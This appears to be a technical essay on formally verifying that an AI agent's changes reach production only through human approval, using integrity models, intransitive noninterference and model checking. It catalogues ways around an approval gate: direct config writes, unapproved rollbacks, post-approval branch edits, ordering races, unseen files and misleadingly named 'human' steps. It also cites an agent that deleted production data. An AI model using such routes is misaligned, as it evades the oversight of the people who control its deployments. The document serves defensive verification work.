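# Proving that an AI agent's outputs cannot reach production without human approval

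## How an agent's output reaches production

An approval gate is a step in software delivery at which an authorized person must approve a change before it takes effect in production. Production is the live system that serves users, including the running program and the settings and data it reads while it runs. Organizations kept unfinished code out of production long before AI agents existed. *Integrity Policies* (2009), a set of University of Illinois course slides on computer security, includes the requirement that programmers develop and test their programs on a non-production system. Code now often comes from an AI agent, a system built on a language model that writes files, runs commands and calls other software to carry out a task. Formal methods, which establish properties of systems by mathematical proof or exhaustive checking, offer a way to show that the agent can affect production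 only through the gate.

Agents already write most of the code at some companies. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). The figure comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public. From July to September, the average engineer there contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line, as Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* also reported. Infobae pointed out that the prospectus does not define a contribution or say how much of the code reaches production without human changes. Even when nobody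 changed the code, someone may have reviewed it. Thubron, in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written*, collected figures from other companies, including 75% at Google and 60% at Airbnb, and warned that some companies count new code while others count shipped code or work done with AI help.

All this adds to reviewers' workload. Routine human approval scales poorly and erodes vigilance, according to Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post on securing agents. A later section covers careless approval. A change that takes effect with no approval is a different failure, which more careful reviewers can't prevent because they never see the change.

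### One change through a small pipeline

At a hypothetical online bookshop, a customer notices a delivery charge that is a cent too high, and an engineer asks an AI agent to correct the rounding. The agent cannot edit the main branch, which is the official version of the shop's code. It instead rewrites two lines on another branch, a separate copy in the same code repository, and requests a review. The reviewer, an employee with the right to approve changes, compares the new lines with the old ones, finds them correct and approves them. The repository merges the change, meaning it copies the change into the main branch, only after this approval, a requirement called an approval gate.

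No person needs to act after this point. A build service fetches the main branch, adds the outside libraries the code depends on, and packs everything into an artifact, a file that the shop's servers can run. A deployer, another automatic service, installs the artifact and restarts the program. For each order, the program looks up the delivery rate in a configuration store, a small database of settings that the shop can change without rebuilding anything. The rate might be €3.20 for a parcel under a kilogram. The program then applies the corrected rounding and charges the customer.

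The agent's two lines reached production as intended, after a person approved them. In data-flow analysis, the source is where untrusted data enters, and the sink is where it must not arrive without approval. In the bookshop, the agent is the source and production is the sink.

### Two ways around the reviewer

Suppose the agent also updates the shop's delivery rates. Every Monday it reads the carriers' price lists and writes the new rates into the configuration store. One Monday it misplaces a decimal point and writes €32.00. Production reads the wrong rate when it processes the next order. The main branch has not changed, the build service has not run, and the reviewer has seen nothing. This is a data path, a route by which content the agent produced reaches production through copies or computations.

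A control path lets the agent's behavior determine whether something happens, when it happens, or which of several things happens, and it need not carry any content. For example, suppose the deployer accepts a rollback command, which reinstalls an earlier artifact when the current one malfunctions, and the agent monitors the error logs at night and is allowed to issue the command. Every artifact the deployer can install contains only code that a reviewer once approved. But the agent can reinstall last month's version, with its rounding error and perhaps a security hole that the shop has since closed, without anyone approving the rollback. An auditor who compared every byte of the running program with the record of approved code would not detect the problem.

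Both paths begin with a permission that someone granted for a sensible reason. An agent with a working production credential may not need the pipeline, as when an agent erased a company's production data in the PocketOS deletion.

### Integrity, confidentiality and the ordering of labels

The rates and the rollback are failures of integrity, which concerns what a party can affect, rather than confidentiality, which concerns what a party can learn. Much of computer security developed to protect secrets, and habits from that work can mislead here. *Integrity*, a Purdue University lecture on access control, points out that a program must read a secret to leak it but can introduce bad data without reading anything. Removing the agent's access to customer records would protect customers' privacy but would not make the delivery charges any safer.

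Secrecy and integrity also restrict information flow in opposite directions, because secrecy allows information to flow only toward more secret places and integrity allows it to flow only toward less trusted ones. If one label has to serve both purposes, no information can flow between the levels, so Ray (2018), in lecture notes on access control, recommends independent labels. The bookshop's rates table needs independent labels because every customer may see it but very few parties should be able to change it. Microsoft accordingly puts two labels on each piece of data an agent takes in, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it.

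An integrity label marks how much trust data or a process deserves, and the labels are ordered. The bookshop needs only two: low for the agent and whatever it writes, and high for production and whatever is allowed to affect it. Combining low data with high data produces low data. A larger company might use sets of teams as labels, so that code labeled {web, payments} has approval from both teams. One label ranks at or below another if the second includes every team in the first. The labels {web} and {payments} are not comparable, and a file that mixes code from both gets the empty set because neither team has approved the whole file. The empty set is the greatest lower bound of those two labels. A lattice is an ordering in which any two labels have a greatest lower bound and a least upper bound. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) bases its theory on Denning's axioms for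 information flow.

### Biba's two rules

Ken Biba set out rules for integrity labels in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE Corporation report for the US Air Force. By integrity he meant that a system keeps to a defined code of behavior, whatever the quality of that code. Similarly, a proof about the approval gate can show that a person approved a change, but not that the change is good.

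Biba's model consists of subjects, which act, and objects, which hold information. Every subject and object has an integrity level; write i(x) for the level of x. The policy he called strict integrity has two main rules:

- A subject s may observe an object o only if i(s) ≤ i(o).
- A subject s may modify an object o only if i(o) ≤ i(s).

Under Biba's rules, a subject may not take input from below its own level or write above it. His definitions are broad enough to cover both of the bookshop's leaks. He treated running a program as a way of observing it, because the subject gets its instructions from the program, so production observes the artifact it runs. He also treated one subject invoking another as a kind of modification, because the call changes what the receiving subject does next. A subject may therefore invoke only subjects at or below its own level. This closes the control path,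 because the low agent may not order the high deployer to roll back. The rules also close the data path, because the agent may not write the rates table if it is labeled high, and production may not read it if it is labeled low.

Each rule governs a single access, but together they constrain chains of accesses of any length. Biba defined an information transfer path as a series in which subject s₁ observes object o₁ and modifies o₂, subject s₂ observes o₂ and modifies o₃, and so on to a last object oₙ₊₁. At every step the two rules give i(oₖ₊₁) ≤ i(sₖ) ≤ i(oₖ). Because ≤ is transitive, i(oₙ₊₁) ≤ i(o₁), so the last object's integrity level cannot be higher than the first's. Biba needed a result about chains because many threats are indirect. A malicious program can affect a protected file without writing to it, by leaving data or code that a trusted program will later use.

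The same rules also block the rounding fix. The reviewer is a high subject and the branch is a low object, so the reviewer is not allowed even to read it. Biba also described two policies looser than strict integrity. Under the low-water mark policy, a subject may read anything, but its own level then drops to that of the lowest object it has read. Under the ring policy, levels stay fixed and a subject may read anything, but the limits on writing and invoking remain. Only strict integrity had much lasting influence, according to Young's University of Texas lecture *Modeling Integrity*. It is what people now usually mean by "the Biba model". The bookshop would fare as follows under each policy.

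| Access in the bookshop | Strict integrity | Low-water mark | Ring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer reads the low branch, then changes the high main branch | May not read | May read, then may not change main | May do both |
| Production reads a rates table with a low label | May not | May, and drops to low | May, and stays high |
| Agent writes a rates table with a high label | May not | May not | May not |
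| Agent orders the deployer to roll back | May not | May not | May not |

Only the ring policy lets the fix ship, but it also lets production use the agent's rates, because it makes each high-integrity subject responsible for judging what it reads. The low-water mark policy is hardly practical for a reviewer, who could approve nothing more after reading one branch, and Biba noted that a subject can recover only by starting afresh. The shop needs a policy that lets data move from low to high integrity only at the reviewer. David Clark and David Wilson described this kind of transfer in 1987. A certified procedure takes in untrusted data and either turns it into trusted data or rejects it, and separation of duty prevents the person who certifies a procedure from also running it.

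### The claim, and why testing cannot establish it

The proof must show that every chain of data or control flow from the agent to production passes through an approval gate, where an authorized person approves the change before it takes effect. The next section formalizes this requirement as noninterference, a property defined by comparing what happens in production under different agent actions.

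The claim covers everything the agent could do with its permissions, which may be far more than it usually does. A proof that relied on the agent's good intentions would be only as strong as the evidence for them. Microsoft's rule of thumb also justifies this broad scope: whatever an agent can do at a user's request, it can also do because the model makes a mistake or an attacker has hidden instructions in the text it reads.

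In the 1970s, security engineers called a component that must handle this worst case a reference monitor. It decides on every access that a subject makes to an object, and Biba gave three conditions for it: it must check every access, no unauthorized party may alter it, and its behavior must provably follow the policy. The bookshop's merge step may well meet the third condition, since it never merges a change without an approval, but it fails the first because neither the rates nor the rollback command passes through it.

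A tester could find both of those leaks, and a single test that gets around the gate refutes the claim. Passed tests cannot prove it, because each shows only that the gate held for one sequence of actions under one set of conditions. If the deployer accepts a rollback only in the hour after an alarm, a test that issues the command at any other time will pass even though the path exists. Testing every sequence is also impractical. With ten kinds of action, there are 10¹² sequences of twelve actions, which would take more than thirty years to test at a thousand per second.

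Random sampling is not enough at the scale on which companies now run agents. Soni reported for Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026. The company screens every action before an agent carries it out; it counted more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000. If a tester drew a million actions at random from such a stream and found no way around the gate in any of them, the true rate could still be as high as about three in a million at the usual 95% confidence, or some 3,000 unapproved effects a month. Even that estimate assumes that next month's actions will resemble the sample, and an attacker who steers an agent has reason to look for the rare action that gets around the gate. Biba's theorem instead requires checking each kind of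 access that the system permits, perhaps a few dozen for the bookshop, and the conclusion then holds for every chain that those accesses can form.

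## Stating the requirement as noninterference through a reviewer

Biba's rules forbid particular reads and writes, so they protect production only if someone has correctly identified everything that counts as a read or a write. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, pointed out that a system can obey a perverse reading of access rules and still be obviously insecure. Noninterference instead rules out an effect, whatever mechanism might produce it. One party does not interfere with another if nothing the first does changes what the second observes.

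*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced noninterference. Much of the later work applied it to military secrets, but it suits integrity equally well. In one of the paper's examples, if the commands that create, change and delete a file do not interfere with a certain user, then nobody can use those commands to change what that user reads in the file. In the bookshop, the agent issues the commands and production is the user that reads. Reading includes running code, as it did for Biba.

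### Deleting the agent's actions

Goguen and Meseguer model a system as a state machine that starts in an initial state s₀. Each action moves it to a next state, and each party observes something in every state. Later authors call the parties domains and write dom(a) for the domain that performs action a. The bookshop's domains are the agent, the reviewer and the deployer. The deployer's domain here includes production, so it observes both the installed artifact and the delivery rates. The model can include a human reviewer because Goguen and Meseguer meant it to cover partly or even entirely manual systems.

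A policy is a set of arrows between domains, where u → v means that u may influence v directly. Every domain may influence itself. For a sequence of actions α, let purge(α, u) be the sequence that remains after deleting every action whose domain has no arrow to u. Let s₀·α be the state that the system reaches from s₀ by performing α. The system is secure if, for every sequence α and every domain u,

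obs(u, s₀·α) = obs(u, s₀·purge(α, u)).

The equation means that u observes exactly what it would have observed if the deleted actions had never happened. It compares two runs, so noninterference is a hyperproperty, meaning that nobody can tell from one run alone whether the system has it.

If the bookshop's policy has no arrow from the agent to the deployer, the purge deletes all of the agent's actions, so production has to run the same code whether the agent corrected the rounding or did nothing. The fix can never ship, however many people approve it. If the shop adds the arrow, the purge deletes none of the agent's actions, and the equation no longer restricts what the agent does to production.

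Rushby met this dilemma in an encryption device, where messages had to travel from one side to the other, but only through the encryption unit or a bypass for their headers. He considered what a policy like agent → reviewer → deployer, with no direct arrow from agent to deployer, could mean under the purge definition. The only satisfactory reading he found was that the reviewer consists of two isolated halves, one that reads the agent's work and one that instructs the deployer.

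Integrity labels do not help either. A policy is transitive if u → v and v → w always imply u → w, and Rushby proved that ordered labels can express exactly the transitive policies. The bookshop needs an intransitive policy, so no labeling of the agent, the reviewer and the deployer can express it.

### The labeler and the assured pipeline

The need for such policies came up in work on integrity. Boebert and Kain (1985), in *A Practical Alternative to Hierarchical Integrity Policies*, proposed type enforcement, in which a table lists which domains may read or write which types of data. With it they could build an assured pipeline, a chain of processing steps that data cannot skip. In the classic case, the labeler problem, a user may send a file to the printer, but the file must not print until a labeler has marked it (Pinsky, *Absorbing Covers and Intransitive Non-Interference*). A type enforcement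 table can enforce this by letting only the labeler turn unlabeled files into labeled ones and letting the printer driver read only labeled files.

According to the *Handbook of Information Security Management*, labeling is easier to verify when a separate program does it. A printer driver is large, and it is hard to prove that a modified driver labels every document accurately, but someone can check all of a small program that only labels documents. The bookshop has a person in the labeler's position, so it has the same pipeline structure but not this assurance that the middle step works correctly.

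Engineers still build pipelines this way. In *Runtime flexibility of SELInux*, a mailing-list discussion of a Linux access-control system, someone asked how to stop a process from bypassing a stage in a chain. A respondent recommended type enforcement because it supports intransitive relationships.

### The intransitive purge

A table of permissions is also a mechanism rather than a definition of security. Haigh and Young (1987) supplied the matching definition in *Extending the Noninterference Version of MLS for SAT*, while working on Honeywell's design for a secure computer, the Secure Ada Target. They saw that whether an action may influence another domain depends on what happens afterwards. The purge should delete an agent's action only if no reviewer action comes between it and the deployer.

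Rushby made this precise with two functions. The set sources(α, u) contains every domain from which a chain of permitted influences leads to u within α. Writing ε for the empty sequence and aα for action a followed by α, he defined:

- sources(ε, u) = {u}.
- sources(aα, u) = sources(α, u) ∪ {dom(a)} if dom(a) → v for some v in sources(α, u). Otherwise sources(aα, u) = sources(α, u).
- ipurge(ε, u) = ε.
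- ipurge(aα, u) = a followed by ipurge(α, u) if dom(a) is in sources(aα, u). Otherwise ipurge(aα, u) = ipurge(α, u).

The security equation stays as it was, with ipurge in place of purge. For transitive policies the two functions give the same result.

*A comparison of semantic models for intransitive noninterference* (van der Meyden, 2007) gives an equivalent form that is easier to work by hand. The procedure starts with the set X = {u} and goes through the actions from last to first. If an action's domain may influence some member of X, the procedure keeps the action and adds its domain to X. Otherwise, it deletes the action and leaves X unchanged.

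### A write after the approval

Suppose the agent writes x to its branch, the reviewer approves, the agent writes y to the same branch, and the deployer deploys. The policy is agent → reviewer → deployer, and u is the deployer.

| Action, from last to first | May its domain influence a member of X? | Result | X afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deployer deploys | Yes, itself | Keep | {deployer} |
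| Agent writes y | No | Delete | {deployer} |
| Reviewer approves | Yes, the deployer | Keep | {deployer, reviewer} |
| Agent writes x | Yes, the reviewer | Keep | {deployer, reviewer, agent} |

The purged sequence is "agent writes x, reviewer approves, deployer deploys". Production must therefore run the same code after the four actions as after these three. A deployer that fetches the latest version of the branch installs y in the full run and x in the purged one. This violates the property even if y is a harmless comment, because the definition covers any influence, harmful or not. A deployer that installs the branch as it stood at the moment of approval installs x both times and satisfies the property.

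The original purge would have deleted both writes, so even the deployer that installs only approved code would have failed. Pinsky gives a similar example with the labeler, in which a user writes a file, the labeler marks it, and the user writes again. The intransitive purge removes only the last write.

### Checking one action at a time

The equation covers infinitely many sequences. Rushby's unwinding theorem replaces it with three conditions on single actions. Let view(u, s) be the part of state s that u can see, and let step(s, a) be the state that follows s after action a. Whoever writes the proof chooses the views, and the system is secure if some choice satisfies all three conditions:

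- **Output consistency.** If view(u, s) = view(u, t), then obs(u, s) = obs(u, t).
- **Local respect.** If the policy has no arrow from dom(a) to u, then view(u, step(s, a)) = view(u, s).
- **Weak step consistency.** If view(u, s) = view(u, t) and view(dom(a), s) = view(dom(a), t), then view(u, step(s, a)) = view(u, step(t, a)).

For the bookshop, output consistency means the deployer's view must include everything that determines what production is doing. Local respect means no single action by the agent may change that view. Weak step consistency lets an approval change the deployer's view, but only in a way that depends on what the deployer and the reviewer could already see. An approval that pulled in code from a folder the reviewer cannot read would violate this condition.

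The deployer that fetches the latest branch content cannot satisfy these conditions under any choice of views. That content determines what production runs after the next deployment, so output consistency and weak step consistency together require the deployer's view to include it. The agent's next write then changes that view, which local respect forbids.

The word "weak" marks the difference from the transitive case, where the change in u's view must depend on u's view alone. Haigh and Young kept the stricter condition in their own unwinding theorem, and Rushby used a small example to argue that this does not work. One domain sets a register to 1, and another sets a second register to 2. An intermediary stores the sum in a third register, and the last domain reads only that one. This system is secure, but the stricter condition holds only if the last domain's view includes the first two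 registers. The proof then cannot distinguish the secure system from one in which the last domain reads those registers directly and adds them itself. Rushby checked his own theorem mechanically with the EHDM verification system, and the information-flow proof for the seL4 operating-system kernel later used conditions of the same kind.

For a system made of named stores, such as files and tables, the check is simpler still. Rushby proved that such a system is secure if the policy contains u → v whenever u may change a store that v may read. An engineer can check this condition for the bookshop's stores one by one.

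| Store | Who may change it | Who may read it | Arrow needed | In the policy? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's branch | Agent | Reviewer | agent → reviewer | Yes |
| Main branch | Reviewer | Deployer | reviewer → deployer | Yes |
| Delivery rates | Agent | Production, in the deployer's domain | agent → deployer | No |
| Rollback requests | Agent | Deployer | agent → deployer | No |

The check finds both of the bookshop's leaks, including the control path, once someone lists the rollback requests as a store. It depends on three assumptions about how the system enforces its permissions: what a domain observes depends only on stores it may read, any new value it writes depends only on those same stores, and it changes only stores it has permission to change. The theorem also assumes fixed permissions, although *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited* (2016) extends the theory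 to policies that change over time.

### What one approval lets through

The intransitive purge keeps every agent action that is followed by any reviewer action, even if the reviewer never approved anything. Suppose the agent writes x, the reviewer rejects it, and the deployer installs it anyway. The purge keeps the rejection because the reviewer may influence the deployer, and it keeps the write because the rejection came after it. Nothing is deleted, so both sides of the equation describe the same run, and the equation holds trivially.

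The shop can fix this by putting approvals, and no other actions, in a separate domain called the gate. The agent and the reviewer may each influence the gate, and only the gate may influence the deployer. The purge now deletes both the rejection and x, so a deployer that installs x fails the requirement.

Even then, the definition does not tie an approval to a particular change. If the reviewer rejects x on Monday and approves an unrelated change z on Tuesday, the purge keeps x from then on, and a deployer that installs x on Tuesday evening satisfies the property. The same holds for a file that the agent left on a branch nobody opened. The proof shows only that some approval came between the agent's write and its effect on production, whereas the previous section required a person to approve the change itself. Rushby noted in his encryption example that specifying what the intermediaries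 must do is a separate problem. Here that problem includes making the gate release only what the reviewer approved, which a later section covers.

### An order that no reviewer knew

In *What, Indeed, Is Intransitive Noninterference?* (2007), van der Meyden argued that Haigh and Young's definition also permits flows that an intransitive policy should exclude. His counterexample, which he repeated in *On Notions of Causality and Distributed Knowledge* (2008), has two secret domains, each with its own downgrader to release information, and one recipient.

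The bookshop could reproduce it with a web agent and a payments agent, each with its own reviewer. Each agent may influence only its own reviewer, and both reviewers may influence the deployer. The web agent sets the threshold for free delivery to €40, and the payments agent sets it to €50. The web reviewer approves first, then the payments reviewer. The deployer applies the approved changes in the order in which the agents wrote them, so the later change overwrites the earlier one. Customers therefore need to spend €50 if the web agent wrote first and €40 if the payments agent did.

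The intransitive purge keeps all four actions in their original order. The two runs therefore have different purged sequences, so the definition lets production behave differently in them. Yet each reviewer saw only one agent's work, and even if the reviewers pooled what they had seen, they could not work out which agent wrote first. The agents' timing sets the threshold, and no reviewer could have approved or refused it.

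Van der Meyden's principle is that whatever a domain learns about others must follow from the combined knowledge of the domains that may influence it. He considered the objection that the recipient in his example may legitimately see the order in which the intermediaries act, which ordinary ways of pooling their knowledge leave out. He added that order to the pooled knowledge, but the problem remained because the intermediaries act in the same order in both runs.

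His repair, TA-security, replaces the purged sequence with a nested record of what each domain may know. When a domain acts, it passes on the fact of the action together with everything it was permitted to know at that moment. With αa for α followed by action a:

- ta(u, ε) = ε.
- If dom(a) may not influence u, then ta(u, αa) = ta(u, α).
- Otherwise ta(u, αa) = (ta(u, α), ta(dom(a), α), a).

A system is TA-secure if u observes the same thing after any two sequences that give it the same record. In the example, let w and p be the web and payments agents' writes, and let r₁ and r₂ be the web and payments reviewers' approvals. The web reviewer's record is (ε, ε, w) and the payments reviewer's is (ε, ε, p), whichever agent wrote first. After both approvals the deployer's record is

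((ε, (ε, ε, w), r₁), (ε, ε, p), r₂)

in either case, so production must use the same threshold in both. A deployer that applies changes in the order of approval meets this requirement.

A proof that used Rushby's conditions remains valid despite the counterexample. Van der Meyden showed that a system is TA-secure exactly when some choice of views satisfies those conditions. The store-by-store check also establishes TA-security. It would have caught the free-delivery problem, because any record of which agent wrote first is a store that both agents change, and the policy allows no domain to be directly influenced by both.

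TA-security assumes a deterministic system, in which the same action from the same state always leads to the same next state. The randomness of a language model does not break this assumption, because it only affects which actions the agent chooses, and the definition covers every choice. Two deployment services that race each other would break it. *Intransitive Noninterference in Nondeterministic Systems*, by Engelhardt, van der Meyden and Zhang, proposes several ways to extend the definition to such cases.

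### What the reviewer actually saw

Under TA-security, a domain may pass on information that it was permitted to have but never observed. Van der Meyden compares this to forwarding an email attachment without inspecting it. A reviewer does much the same by approving a branch that includes a compiled file the review tool does not display. The policy allows the agent's file to reach production through the reviewer, even though the reviewer had no chance to judge it.

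Van der Meyden also defined a stricter property, TO-security, under which a domain can pass on only what it has observed. This would rule out the hidden file. However, *Complexity and Unwinding for Intransitive Noninterference* (Eggert, Schnoor and colleagues, 2018) proves that no algorithm can decide TO-security for every finite-state system, whereas TA-security can be decided in time polynomial in the system's size. An organization could still prove TO-security for one particular pipeline, or prove TA-security and separately make sure that the review tool displays everything an approval releases.

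TO-security would still accept x in the Monday rejection example, because the reviewer did see it. TO-security also treats anything that appears on the reviewer's screen as observed, so a reviewer who scrolls past 3,000 changed lines has observed as much as one who reads them all. None of these definitions accounts for the reviewer's judgment. An approval is an action that the reviewer may take at any time, and the equations must hold for every sequence of actions, including those in which the reviewer approves every request as soon as it arrives.

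## Checking every path with graph search and model checking

An engineer can draw the bookshop's pipeline as a graph, with a node for each party or store and an arrow wherever one can influence another. The simplest test of the approval gate is to delete the reviewer and search for a route from the agent to production. Any route found bypasses review, and if there are none, every route in the full graph goes through the reviewer.

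The bookshop's graph has three routes:

- agent → branch → reviewer → main branch → build service → deployer → production
- agent → delivery rates → production
- agent → rollback requests → deployer → production

Without the reviewer, the first route stops at the branch, but the search still reaches production by the other two.

### Dominance and cuts

A node dominates production if every route from the agent to production passes through it. The reviewer would dominate production if the shop also sent rates and rollbacks to them. More likely, a pricing manager would approve the rates and an on-call engineer would approve the rollbacks. None of the three would then dominate production, but together they would form a cut, a set of nodes whose removal leaves no route from the agent to production.

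A cut shows that every route to production passes through a person, but that person may not be entitled to approve the change. Suppose the agent can also send a price change to the on-call engineer, who has no authority over prices. Deleting all three people still removes every route, so the check passes. To find this fault, the shop has to repeat the search for each kind of change, deleting only the people entitled to approve that kind.

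The search takes little compute because it visits each node and each arrow at most once. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) automates it for workflows written in four agent frameworks. The tool extracts the graph from the code, deletes the human steps and reports any route that still leads to a sensitive tool. Its structural checks took about 105 milliseconds on a synthetic graph with 5,000 nodes and 10,713 arrows. The paper's own 18 benchmark workflows had only 5 to 12 nodes each.

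A check like this can pass when it should fail. By default, Agentproof recognizes human steps in one of the frameworks by the word "human" in their names, so an automatic step with a misleading name could hide a route without human approval. Agentproof also searches from the workflow's entry, which can miss edits made after approval. Suppose an agent drafts a change, a reviewer approves it, and a second agent then tidies the formatting. Every route from the entry passes through the reviewer, but nobody reviewed the second agent's edits. To catch this, the search should start from every step at which an agent can write.

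The search can also raise false alarms, because it treats every arrow as usable even when the conditions on two arrows can't both hold. A more serious problem for the bookshop is that the graph doesn't show when things happen. The route agent → branch → deployer is the same whether the deployer installs the branch as it was when approved or the branch's latest content, but installing the latest content lets unapproved content through.

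### The requirement as a formula

Temporal logic can express the order of events. In linear temporal logic (LTL), a formula describes a single run of a system. G φ means that φ holds at every step of the run, and O φ means that φ holds now or held at some earlier step. One might first write the bookshop's requirement as

G(deploy → O approve),

which means that some approval came before every deployment. This formula is too weak, because an approval of one change permits the deployment of another. The stronger formula is, for every version v,

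G(live(v) → O approved(v)).

Nothing is live unless someone approved that same thing earlier.

A formula can easily mean something other than what its writer intended. One of the 15 example policies in Agentproof, labeled "deploy approval", is deploy → F approve. F means "at some later step", so the formula requires approval after the deployment. The monitor that enforces it reports a violation only if a second deployment occurs with no approval since the first, so an agent could deploy once without any approval and pass. Agentproof's policy language has no operators for the past. Xavier and colleagues report that none of their policies needed one, but this policy does if approval is supposed to come first.

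### A model small enough to search by hand

A model checker tests such a formula on a state model, which lists the system's variables and how each action changes them. A small model of the bookshop has three variables: the content of the branch, the set of versions the reviewer has approved, and the version that is live. The agent can write version x or version y to the branch. An approval adds the branch's current content to the approved set. The deployer does nothing until the reviewer has approved one of the agent's versions, and after that it installs whatever is on the branch. The old version is live at the start and counts as approved.

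These variables can take 36 combinations of values, and the actions can reach 21 of them. The checker starts from the initial state, tries every action in every state it reaches, and tests each new state. If a state violates the formula, the checker returns the actions that led there, called a counterexample. TLC, a widely used checker for models in the specification language TLA+, searches breadth-first, so its counterexample is as short as possible, as *COBALT-TLA* (2026) points out. For the bookshop it has four steps:

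| Action | Branch | Approved | Live |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | old | old | old |
| Agent writes x | x | old | old |
| Reviewer approves | x | old, x | old |
| Agent writes y | y | old, x | old |
| Deployer deploys | y | old, x | **y** |

These are the same four actions that failed the intransitive purge in the previous section. Suppose the shop now changes the deployer to install the branch only if the approved set includes the branch's current content. The new model has 17 reachable states, and none violates the formula.

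This result assumes that the deployer checks and installs in one indivisible step. If the model separates the two, the checker finds a five-step counterexample in which the agent writes y after the deployer checks x but before the deployer installs anything. A later section covers models that differ from the real system.

Researchers have recently applied such checks to agents. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) modeled a calendar agent in Alloy, a tool that checks every case up to a size limit. Without rules, Alloy quickly found runs in which the agent emailed private details to colleagues. When the model required steps such as user confirmation before a risky action, Alloy found no such runs, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. In *AgentRFC*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) wrote TLA+ models of five protocols that agents use to call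 tools or work with other software. They checked the models against 11 principles, including that a sensitive operation needs the user's explicit consent before it runs. They found 33 violations across the five protocols and confirmed some by replaying the counterexamples on real software. Models that combined protocols had 20 further violations. A shop that checks its code pipeline and its pricing pipeline separately could likewise miss a path that uses both.

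Of these studies, *ICAN-Deploy* (Qin, Boukhers and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to a release pipeline. It checks how a robot's control software receives a new version, first on trial and then permanently. The model has 38 reachable states and four invariants, which are properties that must hold in every reachable state. One invariant is that only a single named step may change the active version. That step would be a natural place for an approval gate, but in this pipeline it depends on performance measurements rather than a person's decision. The main invariant is that the robot's cryptographic identity never changes during an update. Because that identity deliberately excludes version numbers, the invariant would hold even if an unapproved version went live.

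### Comparing two runs

*TAPAAL HyperLTL* (Gonzalez, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) notes that LTL cannot express noninterference, because noninterference compares two runs and LTL describes one run at a time. This difference affects the bookshop's choice of deployer. Each deployer in the table acts only after at least one approval.

| Deployer | Some approval came earlier | Someone approved the same content earlier | Noninterference |
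| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Installs the latest branch content | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Installs the latest branch content only if the reviewer approved it | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Installs the content saved at the last approval | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Installs the saved content, but also obeys the agent's rollback commands | Holds | Holds | Fails |

All four satisfy the weaker formula, including the one that installs whatever the agent wrote last.

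The second deployer is the repair from the small model. It never installs unapproved content, but the agent can stop an approved fix from going live by writing to the branch again before the deployment. The full run then leaves the old version live, while the purged run, which omits the second write, installs the fix. The agent could hold back a security fix indefinitely this way. In the fourth case, the agent can reinstall only versions that someone once approved, so the stronger formula still holds. An organization that cares only about unapproved content could accept the second deployer and prove the stronger formula. If it also wants to prevent the agent from deciding when approved content is live, it needs noninterference.

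Model checkers can test noninterference by self-composition, which runs two copies of a model side by side and treats each pair of states as one state. "Production is the same in both copies" is then an ordinary invariant. Eggert, van der Meyden and colleagues, in *The Complexity of Intransitive Noninterference*, adapted the idea to the intransitive purge. For the bookshop, their algorithm works as follows:

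1. Choose a reachable state and one action by the agent.
2. Start one copy in that state and the other in the state just after the action.
3. Give both copies the same further actions, but none by a party that the agent may influence directly. A reviewer's action, for instance, could legitimately pass the difference on.
4. If production ever differs between the copies, the system is insecure.

The first deployer's model has 21 reachable states and two agent actions, which gives 42 starting pairs. After that, only the deployer may act. One pair starts just after x is approved, and the agent writes y. The deployer then installs x in the first copy and y in the second.

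For a system with |S| states, |A| actions and |D| domains, checking security under the intransitive purge takes time at most proportional to |S|³·|A|²·|D|. The best earlier bound for this check was doubly exponential. Checking TA-security multiplies the new bound by |A|, because TA-security also covers the order of actions.

### HyperLTL

HyperLTL extends LTL with quantifiers over runs, so that one formula can refer to several runs at once. The bookshop could require

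For every pair of runs π₁ and π₂, if approval and deploy have the same values in both runs at every step, then live must also have the same value in both runs at every step. With G meaning "at every step", this property is written ∀π₁ ∀π₂: G(approval in π₁ = approval in π₂ and deploy in π₁ = deploy in π₂) → G(live in π₁ = live in π₂).

At each step, "approval" is the content the reviewer approves, if any, and "deploy" is whether the deployer acts. If two runs have the same approvals and deployments, production must be the same in both, whatever the agent does. Because HyperLTL compares runs step by step, the model needs an idle action that can take the place of an agent's write.

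This formula gives the same results as noninterference for the four deployers. It also detects a fault that the intransitive purge does not. In the previous section's example, the reviewer rejected x on Monday and approved z on Tuesday, and the deployer then installed x. In a second run, the agent could write something else on Monday, and the reviewer could reject that too. Both runs would have the same approvals and deployments, but production would differ.

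Self-composition and a standard model checker are enough to check formulas that use only ∀. Systems with an element of chance can need more. For example, if two deployment services race each other, production may differ between runs even when the agent does nothing. The shop might then require only that for every run there be another in which the agent acts differently and production is the same. This requirement has the form ∀∃. Each further switch between ∀ and ∃ can add another exponential to the computation needed for checking.

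*OmegaHyper* (Pacheco, 2026) presents a recent checker that handles any HyperLTL formula on a finite model. On 120 published benchmarks, nearly all with a single switch of quantifier, it settled 22 that neither of two earlier tools of the same type could settle within 1,000 seconds. Other tools limit their search to runs of a fixed maximum length. They often find violations in larger models but generally cannot prove that a property holds.

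### When there are too many states

The number of states grows much faster than the pipeline does, a problem engineers call state explosion. With 20 versions instead of two, the three variables of the small model have about 462 million combinations of values. In *Pramana* (2026), a study of how agents verify claims, three small TLA+ models had 38,563 states in total, but a search of a slightly larger model ran out of computing power after passing 166 million states. A full run of the checks in *PaxosLease Revisited* (2026) takes more than 40 hours on a small server, mostly for searches of several billion states.

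Comparing two runs makes the problem worse because the checker has to consider pairs of states. Khan's model of an approval gate, described below, has about 75 million states, so its self-composition could have up to 5.6 × 10¹⁵ pairs.

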